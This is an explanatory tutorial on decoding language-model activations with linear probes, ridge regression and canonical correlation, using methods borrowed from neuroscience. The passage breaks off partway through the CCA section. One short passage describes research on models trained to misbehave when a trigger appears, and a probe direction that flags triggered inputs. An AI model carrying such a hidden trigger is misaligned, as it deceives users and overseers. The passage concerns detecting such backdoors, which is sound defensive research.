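# Decoding what a language model's internal states carry at each time step

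## What a language model's internal state is and what decoding it means

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The calculation runs in successive stages called layers, and each layer computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token. These vectors are the model's internal states, or activations. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in them. Whatever information they carry is a by-product of training, which adjusts the formula until its predictions are good.

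Decoding an activation means fitting a second formula, usually a much simpler one, that takes the activation and predicts something the researcher already knows, such as the word just read or whether the current sentence is inside a quotation. The researcher then tests the formula on text that wasn't used to fit it. The formula is called a decoder, though machine-learning papers mostly call it a probe. Neuroscientists developed much of this procedure using brain recordings, and their disputes over how to interpret the results also apply to language models.

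### From a sentence to a grid of vectors

GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, processes the text "The capital of France is" as five tokens, one per word. It first looks up a vector for each token in a learned table and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The resulting vector for each token has 768 numbers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also uses GPT-2 small as an example.

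Twelve layers follow. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and each transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel; each head gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, mixes information from their vectors in those proportions, and adds the result to the current vector. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the whole layer as a sum:

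$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_0$ stands for the starting vectors and $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$ (the formula leaves out a rescaling step). The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an output table turns the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, ideally with a high score for " Paris".

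Writing $h_\ell^t$ for the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the pass leaves behind a grid:

| | The | capital | of | France | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| after layer 12 | $h_{12}^1$ | $h_{12}^2$ | $h_{12}^3$ | $h_{12}^4$ | $h_{12}^5$ |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| after layer 1 | $h_1^1$ | $h_1^2$ | $h_1^3$ | $h_1^4$ | $h_1^5$ |
| start | $h_0^1$ | $h_0^2$ | $h_0^3$ | $h_0^4$ | $h_0^5$ |

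That makes 65 vectors, or 49,920 numbers, for five words.

The residual-stream picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which makes several observations that matter for decoding. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Heads move information between tokens, so the vector at "is" may hold a lot of information about "France" and little about "is". Rotating the whole space, and the model's weights to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect any one of the 768 coordinates to mean one thing, and decoders normally combine all of them. The stream also carries the output of far more neurons than it has dimensions, about 100 times as many by the paper's count halfway up a 50-layer transformer.

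### Position as time

The vector at position $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) includes this property in its definition of the problem. If "is" became "was", the first four columns of the grid would not change. Each column shows the model's state after it has read the text up to that token, so each row, read from left to right, is a time series. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) study activations as a time series. They measured how closely activations resemble earlier ones in the same passage, and found that the number of dimensions the activations occupy grows steadily as the text goes on.

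Time steps here are ordered by which computations depend on which, and this order has little to do with clock time. When a transformer reads a prompt, the hardware computes all positions of a layer in parallel. The model goes token by token only when it writes. The grid's second axis, depth, is also ordered. Each layer passes information to later positions and higher layers, but not to lower layers, so layer 3 at "is" cannot receive anything from layer 8 at "France". Information from a higher layer can reach a lower one only through a token that the model writes and then reads again.

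Recurrent networks, the older design for text, instead carry a fixed-size state forward and update it with each new token, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, so everything the network retains about the past must fit into that state. Barez and colleagues trace the study of such states back to Elman, who in 1991 followed how a small network's state changed with each word of a sentence. Karpathy and colleagues later found single units in recurrent networks that tracked quotations and line length. State-space models, a more recent family, also carry a fixed-size state forward, typically with an update that is linear in the old state.

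A failed decoding means different things in recurrent networks and transformers. If a quantity is missing from a recurrent network's full state, the network has lost it. A transformer whose state at the current token lacks the quantity may still hold it at the token where it was first computed, perhaps four hundred tokens earlier, and an attention head can retrieve it when it becomes relevant.

Each time step in a speech model is a short slice of audio, so its decoded time course is measured in different units from a text model's. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied transformers that take in recorded speech this way. A spoken word covers a varying number of steps, and its identity was typically recoverable at only a few of them. The researchers therefore counted a word as recovered if it appeared at any step within its span.

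### Four kinds of target

A researcher has to choose what to reconstruct, and the choice determines what a good score would mean.

Decoding an internal state can mean recovering the model's input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from a model's activations.

Another is a hidden variable of the process that produced the text, such as the division of a story into events, which influences the words but isn't one of them. Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part predictable from the preceding context and a part that is new, and the predictable part separated stories into their events. Since the text does not contain hidden variables as tokens, someone has to supply the correct labels. If a researcher labels event boundaries badly, the decoding score will be low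 even when the activation is perfectly informative.

The third target of decoding is the model's upcoming output. Sternberg and colleagues played their models the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", and "London" could be decoded from the intermediate layers although nobody had said it. For the strongest model, the correct answer was among the ten best candidates at some layer for about 42% of the similar prompts they tested.

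Finally, the target can be the activation itself. Copying the vector would give a perfect score, so the reconstruction has to be restricted to be informative. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation $x$ as $Dz$, where $D$ is a large learned dictionary of directions and $z$ gives the amount of each. Its training penalises using many directions at once. If a few directions suffice, we can try to work out what each one represents.

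### Reconstructing a sound from a brain, and a number from a vector

The forerunner in neuroscience is called stimulus reconstruction. Akbari, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2019), in *Towards reconstructing intelligible speech from the human auditory cortex*, define its auditory form as finding the best approximation of a sound from the neural activity it evokes. Pasley, David and colleagues (2012), in *Reconstructing Speech from Human Auditory Cortex*, recorded neural activity through electrodes on the surface of the temporal lobe while fifteen neurosurgical patients listened to words and sentences. They aimed to reconstruct the spectrogram of the speech, which is its energy at each acoustic frequency over time.

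Their basic decoder was a linear map. To estimate the energy in one frequency band, it multiplies each electrode's signal by a fixed weight and adds up the products. For a language model the recipe is the same, with the coordinates of an activation in place of electrodes:

$$\hat{y}_t = w_1 h^t_1 + w_2 h^t_2 + \dots + w_{768} h^t_{768} + b$$

Fitting means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the estimates $\hat{y}$ are close to the true values $y$, usually with a penalty on large weights. The activation and the target can come from different time steps, and the number of steps between them is the lag. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* that a linear map assumes a change in the input produces a proportional change in the output. If that is roughly true, a linear map needs less data than a flexible one; otherwise it will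 miss part of the relationship.

How well the decoder does on the data used for fitting says almost nothing. With 768 weights and a constant one can generally hit 769 target values exactly, even if they are random numbers. Hence the held-out data. Pasley and colleagues, in their tests on isolated words, fitted the map on all words but one and then reconstructed the missing word. Montoya-Martínez, Vanthornhout and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of number and placement of EEG electrodes*, who decoded the loudness contour of a story from scalp recordings of 90 listeners, cut each recording into seven parts and tested on each part in turn after fitting on the other six. For text it is safer to hold out whole passages than scattered tokens, because an activation resembles its neighbours. In the two models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the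 variance of an activation. (Some of that comes free, since 500 vectors span a sizeable part of the space whatever they contain.)

Two measures of fit recur. Correlation, $r$, runs from −1 to 1 and registers whether the estimate rises and falls with the target, ignoring scale and offset. Variance explained compares the decoder's squared errors with those of the laziest possible guess, the average $\bar{y}$ of the target:

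$$R^2 = \frac{E_{\text{mean}} - E_{\text{decoder}}}{E_{\text{mean}}}, \qquad E_{\text{decoder}} = \sum_t (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2, \qquad E_{\text{mean}} = \sum_t (\bar{y} - y_t)^2$$

A perfect decoder has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the mean has an $R^2$ of 0. Correlation and $R^2$ can differ greatly. If the true values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the decoder returns 10, 20, 30, 40, the correlation is 1 while $R^2$ is −485. For targets that are categories, such as words, researchers report accuracy instead.

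Pasley and colleagues got a mean correlation of 0.28, so even after the best rescaling, the reconstructions explained only about 8% of the variance. The correlation averaged 0.43 in the four patients with dense electrode grids and 0.19 in the six with five or fewer responsive electrodes. These reconstructions were poor, but in every patient they scored higher than shuffled reconstructions, so a low score can still reflect a real relation.

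Much of this applies directly to language models. Like an electrode grid, a residual stream provides many channels with a continuous value at every step, and the regression is identical. But *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists several advantages that researchers studying artificial networks have over neuroscientists: they can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, the recordings have no noise, the neurons don't change from day to day, and any neuron can be switched off or set to a chosen value. Apart from rounding differences between machines, a rerun gives the same numbers. A low decoding score therefore has fewer possible explanations in a language model than in a brain. The electrodes could explain part of a low score for Pasley's team, but someone decoding GPT-2 has to conclude that the decoder has the wrong form, that there was too little data, that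 the labels are noisy, or that the information is not in that vector. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, wants to use the same transparency to test neuroscience's tools, by checking whether they find what they should in artificial networks.

### Present, extractable, used

Suppose a decoder correctly predicts the country from the vector at "is" in held-out sentences of the form "The capital of … is". At least three different claims might follow, which papers do not always distinguish.

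The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some function of the activations, however complicated, gives back the country. This is almost automatically true for language models. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different texts lead to different activations, so anything one could work out from the text could in principle be worked out from the activations. Their result holds even before training, so presence alone is no sign that the model has learned anything. Glaser and colleagues make a similar point about the eye. A powerful enough decoder could sort photographs by content from recordings of the retina, but this would not show that the retina's job is to classify images.

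A stronger claim is that a simple decoder can extract the information. If it can, we learn something about the format in which the activations hold the information, but only relative to that decoder. Sternberg and colleagues used three methods to look for the current spoken word in the same activations of one model. They found it among the top ten candidates for 62% of words by applying the model's own output layer, 68% by comparing the activations with the model's activations for written text, and 88% by training a linear probe. Likewise, if a linear probe fails, the information may still be present.

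The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that its output would change if the information did. No decoding score establishes this. Barez and colleagues note that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may have learned to detect something merely correlated with its target. In the capital-city example, an intervention would test the claim by replacing the part of the vector that the decoder relies on with the corresponding part from a sentence about Italy, then checking whether the output changes from " Paris" to " Rome".

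In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) warn against inferring what the brain represents from what a decoder can find. Decoders applied to brain scans recover the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from the area known as MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Ranking the two areas by decoding score would therefore get their roles backwards. The decoder seems to rely on a response bias that has little to do with how either area encodes motion.

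The middle claim is sometimes enough. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A single direction, computed from a few prompts unrelated to the trigger, separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The direction is useful as an alarm whether or not the model's misbehaviour depends on it.

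## Fitting a linear decoder to recorded activations

Fitting a linear decoder takes about one line of code, and most of the mistakes that spoil a result happen before that line runs. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model keeps count of open brackets as it reads program code. The work goes in this order:

1. Compute the target, the number of brackets still open, at every token of every file.
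2. Run the model over the files and save one layer's activation at every token.
3. Take out the first position of each file.
4. Divide the files into a training set and a test set, keeping each file whole.
5. Centre and scale the data, using means and spreads from the training files only.
6. Choose how strongly to penalise large weights, by trial fits inside the training set.
7. Fit the decoder again on all the training files with that penalty.
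8. Score it on the test files, once.

### Preparing the data

The target needs a rule that covers every token, including awkward ones. A tokeniser may merge "))" into a single token that closes two brackets at once, so the researcher has to decide whether the count applies before or after the token. It also matters which part of the text the target depends on. The model could work out the number of open brackets from what it has already read. The number of tokens until the next bracket closes depends on text it hasn't reached, so a decoder for that target would measure a forecast. (Both examples use a lag of zero.)

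The saved activations form a matrix $X$ with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and the targets form a column vector $s$ with one entry per token.

The first position of each file needs separate treatment because its vector depends on a single token. Many models put the same start marker in front of every text, which makes this vector identical in every file and therefore uninformative. In many transformers it is also far longer than the vectors that follow, so a few hundred copies of it can distort the means and spreads of the whole data set. Crosse, Zuk and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, give similar advice for EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. They recommend discarding the first 500 to 1,000 milliseconds of every recording because the brain responds more strongly to the onset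 of a sound than to its later changes.

Centring subtracts each column's average. Scaling divides by a measure of spread, either each coordinate's own standard deviation or one number common to all coordinates. A coordinate that varies little needs a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty discourages large weights, so the decoder tends to make little use of it. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation removes that disadvantage, while dividing by a common number does not. Crosse and colleagues recommend the common number for EEG, to preserve the relative strength of the channels. In a residual stream a few coordinates can vary far more than the rest, so both methods are worth trying on the training files.

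The averages and spreads should come from the training files alone, since the test files stand in for unseen text. Studies often follow this rule only loosely. In a typical case, *Auditory Encoding of Natural Speech at Subcortical and Cortical Levels*, an EEG study of cognitive decline, scaled its speech features with training statistics but standardised the EEG over the whole recording before splitting it. This probably does little harm, because an average over activations contains no information about the target. Preparatory steps that use the target, such as keeping only the coordinates that correlate with it, do more harm if they include the test files.

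### Why whole documents

Suppose the bracket count stays at 3 for forty tokens, and a random split puts thirty-two of them in the training set and eight in the test set. Each test token then has nearby training tokens with similar activations and the same target. A decoder with a couple of thousand weights can score well by learning to recognise this stretch of the file, even if the model doesn't count brackets.

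The best measurements of this effect come from brain data. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) used *LITcoder*, a software library for encoding models, to predict fMRI scans of people listening to stories. They compared three ways of splitting the recordings into training and test sets. Assigning time points at random gave substantially higher scores than assigning whole blocks of time, and trimming the edges of the blocks lowered the scores further.

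Random splits can also reverse a conclusion. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) predicted brain responses from each layer of GPT2-XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. Across layers, the scores from random splits and contiguous splits correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in another. Intermediate layers did best under contiguous splits, so using random splits to find the most brain-like layer would have tended to pick the wrong one. The paper then tested a set of features with no linguistic content, whose vectors were similar within a passage and orthogonal (completely dissimilar) between passages. These features still got very high scores under random splits.

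Holding out whole documents prevents this kind of leak, but not when the same text appears in two documents. *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2023) addresses that problem in systems that turn brain recordings into sentences. When several people have heard the same sentence, splitting by person puts it in both the training and test sets. Decoders that had scored well under a leaky split scored significantly lower on an extra test set with no overlap. In code, copied files and licence headers can cause the same problem, so it is safer to remove duplicates before splitting or to split by project.

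All three comparisons concern brains, but the mechanism requires only that the signal and the target both change slowly. Activations certainly change slowly, since Lubana and colleagues could explain much of their variance from the preceding tokens.

### Ridge regression

The usual way to fit the weights is ridge regression:

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top s$$

Here $X$ is the centred matrix of training activations, with $n$ rows (tokens) and $p$ columns (coordinates), and $s$ is the centred target. The transpose $X^\top$ is $X$ with rows and columns swapped. The $p \times p$ matrix $X^\top X$ shows how each pair of coordinates varies together, and the $p$ numbers in $X^\top s$ show how each coordinate varies with the target. The identity matrix $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent $-1$ denotes the matrix inverse. The penalty strength is $\lambda \geq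 0$, and the result $w$ has one weight per coordinate. To decode a new activation, we subtract the mean training activation, multiply by $w$, and add the mean training target.

The formula comes from minimising the squared error plus a charge for large weights:

$$\lVert s - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, so $X^\top(Xw - s) + \lambda w = 0$, and solving for $w$ gives the formula above.

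For example, suppose a single coordinate has activations $x = (-1, 0, 1)$ at three tokens, and the targets are $s = (-2, 0, 2)$. Then $X^\top X = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2$ and $X^\top s = 2 + 0 + 2 = 4$, so $w = 4/(2 + \lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | $w$ | estimates | correlation | variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2, 0, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 0.44 |

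For $\lambda = 2$ the errors are −1, 0 and 1, and their squares sum to 2. The squared targets sum to 8, and $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$.

The penalty shrinks the estimates without changing their shape, so the correlation stays at 1 while variance explained drops. On any test set, $R^2$ can't exceed the square of the correlation, which is the value $R^2$ would reach after the best rescaling and shifting of the estimates. The gap between the two shows how much a decoder loses by having the wrong scale or offset. EEG papers mostly report correlation. That is enough to test whether activations follow the bracket count up and down, but correlation ignores errors in scale and offset, which matter if someone wants to read off the count.

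The table also shows that with just one coordinate, every value of $\lambda$ gives the same correlation, so correlation can't be used to choose the penalty. With many coordinates, the penalty changes the shape of the estimates as well as their size, so different penalties can give different correlations.

### What the penalty buys

In the three-token example the penalty only makes the fit worse, because the target is an exact multiple of the activation. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, many of which vary together. Ridge regression treats each principal direction of the data separately. If the squared training values along a direction sum to $d$, the penalty multiplies the unpenalised weight for that direction by $d/(d + \lambda)$, which was $2/4$ in the example with $\lambda = 2$. The weights hardly change along directions with a lot of variation, but they shrink almost to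 zero along directions with very little, where an unpenalised fit depends mostly on chance variation in the sample.

There is a numerical reason too. When columns of $X$ nearly duplicate one another, the inverse of $X^\top X$ becomes unstable, and Crosse, Di Liberto and colleagues (2016), in *The Multivariate Temporal Response Function (mTRF) Toolbox*, warn that even rounding errors can then change the weights a great deal. With more coordinates than samples there is no inverse at all until one adds $\lambda I$. *From sound to source*, which uses ridge regression to predict fMRI responses from the units of artificial networks, is in that position, with 83 training sounds and usually more units than sounds. (Its formula has $n\lambda$ where the one above has $\lambda$, so penalty values from different papers aren't directly comparable.)

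How bad can an unpenalised fit get? Suppose the activations are pure noise with 2,304 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Google's Gemma 2 2B, and the target is noise as well. There are 3,000 independent samples. Centring uses up one degree of freedom, so the target is in effect a random arrow in a space of 2,999 dimensions. The fit can reproduce whatever part of that arrow lies in the 2,304 dimensions spanned by the columns of $X$. On average a random arrow has an equal share of its squared length in every dimension, so the expected variance explained on the training data is

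$$\frac{2304}{2999} \approx 0.77$$

which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, for a relation that doesn't exist. On fresh samples the same decoder does much worse than guessing the mean: if the noise is Gaussian, the expected $R^2$ is around −3.3. With 300,000 samples the in-sample figure would fall to less than 1%.

However, the calculation assumes independent samples, and tokens from the same passage are far from independent, so even 300,000 tokens may not be enough. If the target also changes slowly, the tokens in a few hundred documents may be equivalent to only a few thousand independent samples. Tests against chance can show how high a score could get by accident in that situation.

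### Choosing the penalty without touching the test set

To choose $\lambda$, the researcher divides the training files into groups, or folds, again keeping each file whole. For each candidate value, the researcher fits a decoder on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. The researcher then chooses the value with the best average score. Crosse and colleagues suggest about ten folds, because two would leave only half of the training data for each fit, and fifty would make the fits share so much data that comparing them would reveal little about how much the result varies.

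*Neural Measures of Pitch Processing in EEG Responses to Running Speech* uses nested cross-validation to fit models that predict EEG from sound. On average, the researchers used about 26 trials to fit each model, 6 or 7 to choose the penalty, and 3 or 4 to compute the final score. They repeated the fitting and validation five times before choosing a penalty, and the whole procedure ten times.

Opinions differ on whether a separate test set is necessary. In the 2016 toolbox paper, Crosse and colleagues call it good practice, but they also consider it legitimate to report the score from the same folds that selected the penalty, since they average that score over all trials. The 2021 guidance is to hold out the test set until the end. Omitting the separate test set is probably harmless when the researcher is only choosing one penalty from a short list, but people who decode language models usually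 make more choices. Fitting decoders with 11 penalties at each of 28 layers produces 308 decoders, and the highest score among them is partly due to luck. A researcher who reports only the best layer should use only the training set to choose both the layer and the penalty.

### Decoder weights are not a map

A coordinate can have a large weight in a fitted linear decoder even if it contains no information about the target. Suppose one coordinate equals $s + n$, where $s$ is the target and $n$ is an unrelated disturbance, and another coordinate equals $n$. The perfect decoder subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second coordinate gets as large a weight as the first only because the decoder uses it to remove $n$.

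It is just as easy to underestimate how informative a coordinate is from its weight. If two coordinates are exact copies, ridge regression splits the weight evenly between them, so each looks half as informative as it is. Montoya-Martínez and colleagues point out that multiplying a channel by some factor makes an ordinary least-squares fit divide its weight by the same factor, although the information in the channel is unchanged.

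They also tested what this costs in practice, by removing EEG electrodes and reconstructing the loudness contour of speech from the rest. Repeatedly dropping the electrodes with the smallest weights led to a median correlation of 0.19 at the best number of electrodes, typically 32. Dropping those whose loss would increase the error least after refitting led to 0.22, with 19 electrodes. (Both figures use the best number of electrodes for each listener, so both flatter the method a little.)

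There is a partial remedy, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 and the mTRF toolbox includes. It converts the weights into a pattern that describes how strongly each coordinate varies with the decoder's estimate:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the table of covariances between coordinates and $\hat{s}$ is the decoder's estimate. In the example, with $s$ and $n$ independent and of variance 1, the rows of $\Sigma_x$ are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Multiplying by the weights $(1, -1)$ gives the pattern $(1, 0)$, which correctly assigns nothing to the second coordinate.

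Even the corrected pattern is of limited use for showing which coordinates of a residual stream carry the decoded quantity, because those coordinates are an arbitrary set of axes. The pattern is more useful as a single direction, the one in which the activation tends to move when the quantity increases.

### A model procedure from EEG

The reconstruction example in the mTRF toolbox paper combines most of these steps. Crosse and colleagues used five segments of EEG, each about 155 seconds long, recorded while a person listened to an audiobook. The target was the speech envelope, the overall strength of the sound from moment to moment. They filtered the EEG to between 1 and 15 Hz, reduced it to 128 samples per second, and used 32 of the 128 recorded channels, spread evenly over the head.

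The brain needs time to respond, so the activity that helps to reconstruct a sound comes after it. The decoder therefore used every channel over the 200 milliseconds following each moment:

$$\hat{s}(t) = \sum_{n} \sum_{\tau} r(t + \tau, n)\, g(\tau, n)$$

where $r(t + \tau, n)$ is the signal on channel $n$ at a delay of $\tau$ and $g(\tau, n)$ is its weight. In matrix terms, each delayed copy of a channel is simply another column of $X$. At this sampling rate 200 milliseconds hold about 26 samples, so the decoder had some 830 weights, against roughly 79,000 training samples in four segments.

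They tried eleven penalties from 1 to $2^{20}$, each four times the last. For each penalty, they fitted one decoder per segment, averaged the decoders from four of the five segments, and tested the average on the fifth, repeating this until every segment had been the test segment. They chose the penalty with the best average score.

The reconstructed envelope matched the real one much more closely than a model running the other way, from envelope to EEG, could match the signal at individual electrodes. This is partly because the reconstruction combines all the channels, and partly because it is scored against the envelope, which is known exactly, whereas an EEG signal contains a lot of activity unrelated to the sound. Reconstructions of this kind are still rough. Montoya-Martínez and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.22, which gives an idea of the usual size, although they used a different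 frequency range and a rank-based measure.

The same procedure applies to language models, with documents in place of segments and coordinates in place of channels. Only the averaging of decoders has to change. Averaging works for EEG because each segment has some 20,000 samples to fit 830 weights, but a document of 500 tokens is too short to fit a separate decoder with 2,304 weights reliably. A researcher can instead fit one decoder to all the training documents together. Because $X^\top X$ and $X^\top s$ are sums over tokens, the researcher can compute them once per document, add them up across the training documents, and leave a document out by subtracting its share (with a small correction for the changed means).

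### Language models reading hidden Markov sequences

It is hard to say what a language model should track when it reads ordinary prose. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* by giving pretrained models artificial sequences for which the best possible internal estimate is known exactly.

A hidden Markov model is a process with a few hidden states. At each time step it emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the current state, and then moves to the next state, again by fixed probabilities. A reader sees only the symbols. The best it can do is maintain a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state given all the symbols so far. Suppose there are two states, each of which persists with probability 0.9. State 1 emits A 80% of the time and B otherwise, and state 2 does the reverse. Starting from even odds, the belief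 in state 1 after reading A is 0.80. After a second A it is 0.92, and after a B it falls back to 0.56. That sequence of numbers was the decoding target, except that the experiments used three or four states and the target was a whole list of probabilities. (Ridge regression handles several targets by giving each its own column of weights.)

The researchers mainly studied Qwen-3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers, without training it further. For each hidden Markov process, they generated 4,096 sequences of 2,049 symbols, randomly assigned 80% of the sequences to training and the rest to testing, and recorded activations at positions 4 through 2,048. Because the sequences are drawn independently, splitting by sequence serves the same purpose as splitting by document. However, the training and test sequences come from the same process, so a score applies only to the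 decoder fitted to that process, and another process needs its own decoder.

The decoder has two stages, fitted separately for each layer. Principal component analysis finds the $k$ directions along which the training activations vary most, and ridge regression then predicts the belief from the activations' coordinates along those directions. Setting $k = 8$ leaves almost no room for the overfitting calculated above. The training set holds about 3,277 activations at any one position, so an unpenalised fit to noise would explain about 63% of the variance with all 2,048 dimensions but only about 0.2% with 8.

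Dai and colleagues report the scores mainly as heat maps over layers and positions. For a process with three states, a decoder with 9 components had a high $R^2$ in layers 0 to 3 and again in layers 20 to 26, with a dip between them. At later positions in the sequence, the high-scoring region extended towards earlier layers. With 243 components, the decoder recovered the belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. The middle layers therefore still carry the information, but they seem to spread it over many directions, so a decoder restricted to the few strongest ones misses it. Across nine further processes, 64 to 128 components were generally enough, though more were needed when the symbols indicated the state less reliably.

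At position 4, the beliefs take fewer distinct values than at later positions because so few symbols have appeared. This leaves little variance to explain, so $R^2$ can be low even when the errors are tiny. The researchers therefore also report the mean squared error. Any plot of $R^2$ against position in a text should include it too, since changes in the curve may come from the target rather than the model.

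To check whether the linear map was flexible enough to fit any target, they shuffled the beliefs among the training examples, refitted the decoder with the same number of components and the same penalty, and tested it on the unshuffled test set. This check is weaker than it looks, because testing on new sequences already addresses this concern. A decoder trained on shuffled beliefs learns nothing that carries over to new sequences, so it should score around zero or below whether the original result is interesting or trivial. The check can't show that the model computed anything sophisticated, since a decoder fitted to a vector that only listed the last few symbols might also score well.

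In the patching experiments, the researchers took 1,024 pairs of sequences whose beliefs favoured different hidden states. They ran the model on the first sequence of each pair, changed its activation at one layer and one position using information from the second, and counted how often the model's top prediction became the one implied by the second sequence's belief. They tried replacing the whole vector, replacing only its 8 leading components, and adding the smallest adjustment that makes the decoder output the second sequence's belief.

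The researchers compared two kinds of process, each with four states and four symbols. In one, which they call belief-dominated, the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good prediction has to combine evidence from many steps. In the other, called observation-dominated, the latest symbol nearly identifies the state. All three kinds of patch steered the predictions in both processes, but in the belief-dominated one they failed in layers 0 to 2, where the decoder's $R^2$ was already high. Even replacing the entire vector had no effect in those layers. One explanation is that later layers attend to earlier positions, which the patch doesn't change, and rebuild the estimate from them. Further tests were consistent with this. When the researchers left the current position unpatched, patching only the one before it had little effect, but patching the preceding four to six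 positions often transferred the other sequence's prediction when the symbols were noisy.

This also counts against one of the researchers' reasons for projecting activations onto the leading components, which was to restrict the decoder to features the model uses. Those components are only the directions of greatest variance, and in the early layers the decoder recovered the belief from them even though changing them had no effect.

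Decoding accuracy also did little to distinguish rival explanations. Dai and colleagues fitted decoders to the estimates of simpler methods, including a bigram predictor that uses only the latest symbol. Its predictions were highly decodable for both kinds of process, but patching them worked nearly as well as patching the true belief in the observation-dominated case and had almost no effect in the belief-dominated case. Across both cases, patching was most effective with an estimate based on a short window of recent symbols. The researchers conclude that the models use such approximations, even where a longer memory would improve prediction. This is consistent with the near-perfect decoding of the optimal belief, because a decent approximation usually correlates with what it approximates.

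The results were much the same for Qwen-3-4B, a larger model from the same family, but differed for OLMo-2-1B, which comes from a family that handled long sequences badly. The belief could also be decoded from OLMo-2-1B's activations with a high $R^2$, but no patch moved the model's predictions towards the other sequence's belief, even when it replaced the whole vector.

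## Using canonical correlation when the target has many dimensions

The bracket decoder reconstructed one number at each token. A researcher could instead record how many round, square and curly brackets are open at each point in program code, making the target a vector with three entries. A separate ridge regression for each entry is the right choice for testing whether the model tracks round brackets specifically. But the model may track only the total, or the difference between the round and curly counts. Each entry would then be partly decodable, and the three scores wouldn't show which combination the model represents.

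Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for that combination. It chooses weights for the activation's coordinates and the target's entries together, so that the two weighted sums correlate as highly as possible. Then it finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until one side runs out of dimensions.

Neuroscientists use CCA for the same reason. *Activity Correlations between Direction-Selective Retinal Ganglion Cells Synergistically Enhance Motion Decoding* examines pairs of retinal cells that respond to motion in a preferred direction. The researchers split the path of the moving image and the two cells' responses into segments of about two seconds, with a value every 33 milliseconds. They then used CCA to find the movement patterns that the pair encoded most reliably, without assuming in advance what those patterns were.

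### From two sets of variables to a list of correlations

Let $X$ hold the centred training activations, with $n$ rows (tokens) and $p$ columns (coordinates), and let $Y$ hold the centred targets, with the same $n$ rows and $q$ columns. Three tables of covariances summarise the data: $\Sigma_{xx} = X^\top X/n$ for the activations, $\Sigma_{yy} = Y^\top Y/n$ for the targets, and $\Sigma_{xy} = X^\top Y/n$ between the two. If $a$ is a set of weights for the activations and $b$ a set of weights for the targets, the correlation between the two weighted sums is

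$$\rho(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma_{xy}\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_{xx}\, a}\;\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma_{yy}\, b}}$$

We want the $a$ and $b$ that maximize this correlation. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) gives the standard solution, which takes four steps.

1. Whiten both sides. Whitening replaces the coordinates with new ones that are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. For a single coordinate, it means dividing by the standard deviation. For many, it means rotating to the principal directions, dividing each by its standard deviation, and rotating back, which amounts to multiplying by the matrix $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}$ (or $\Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2}$ for the targets).
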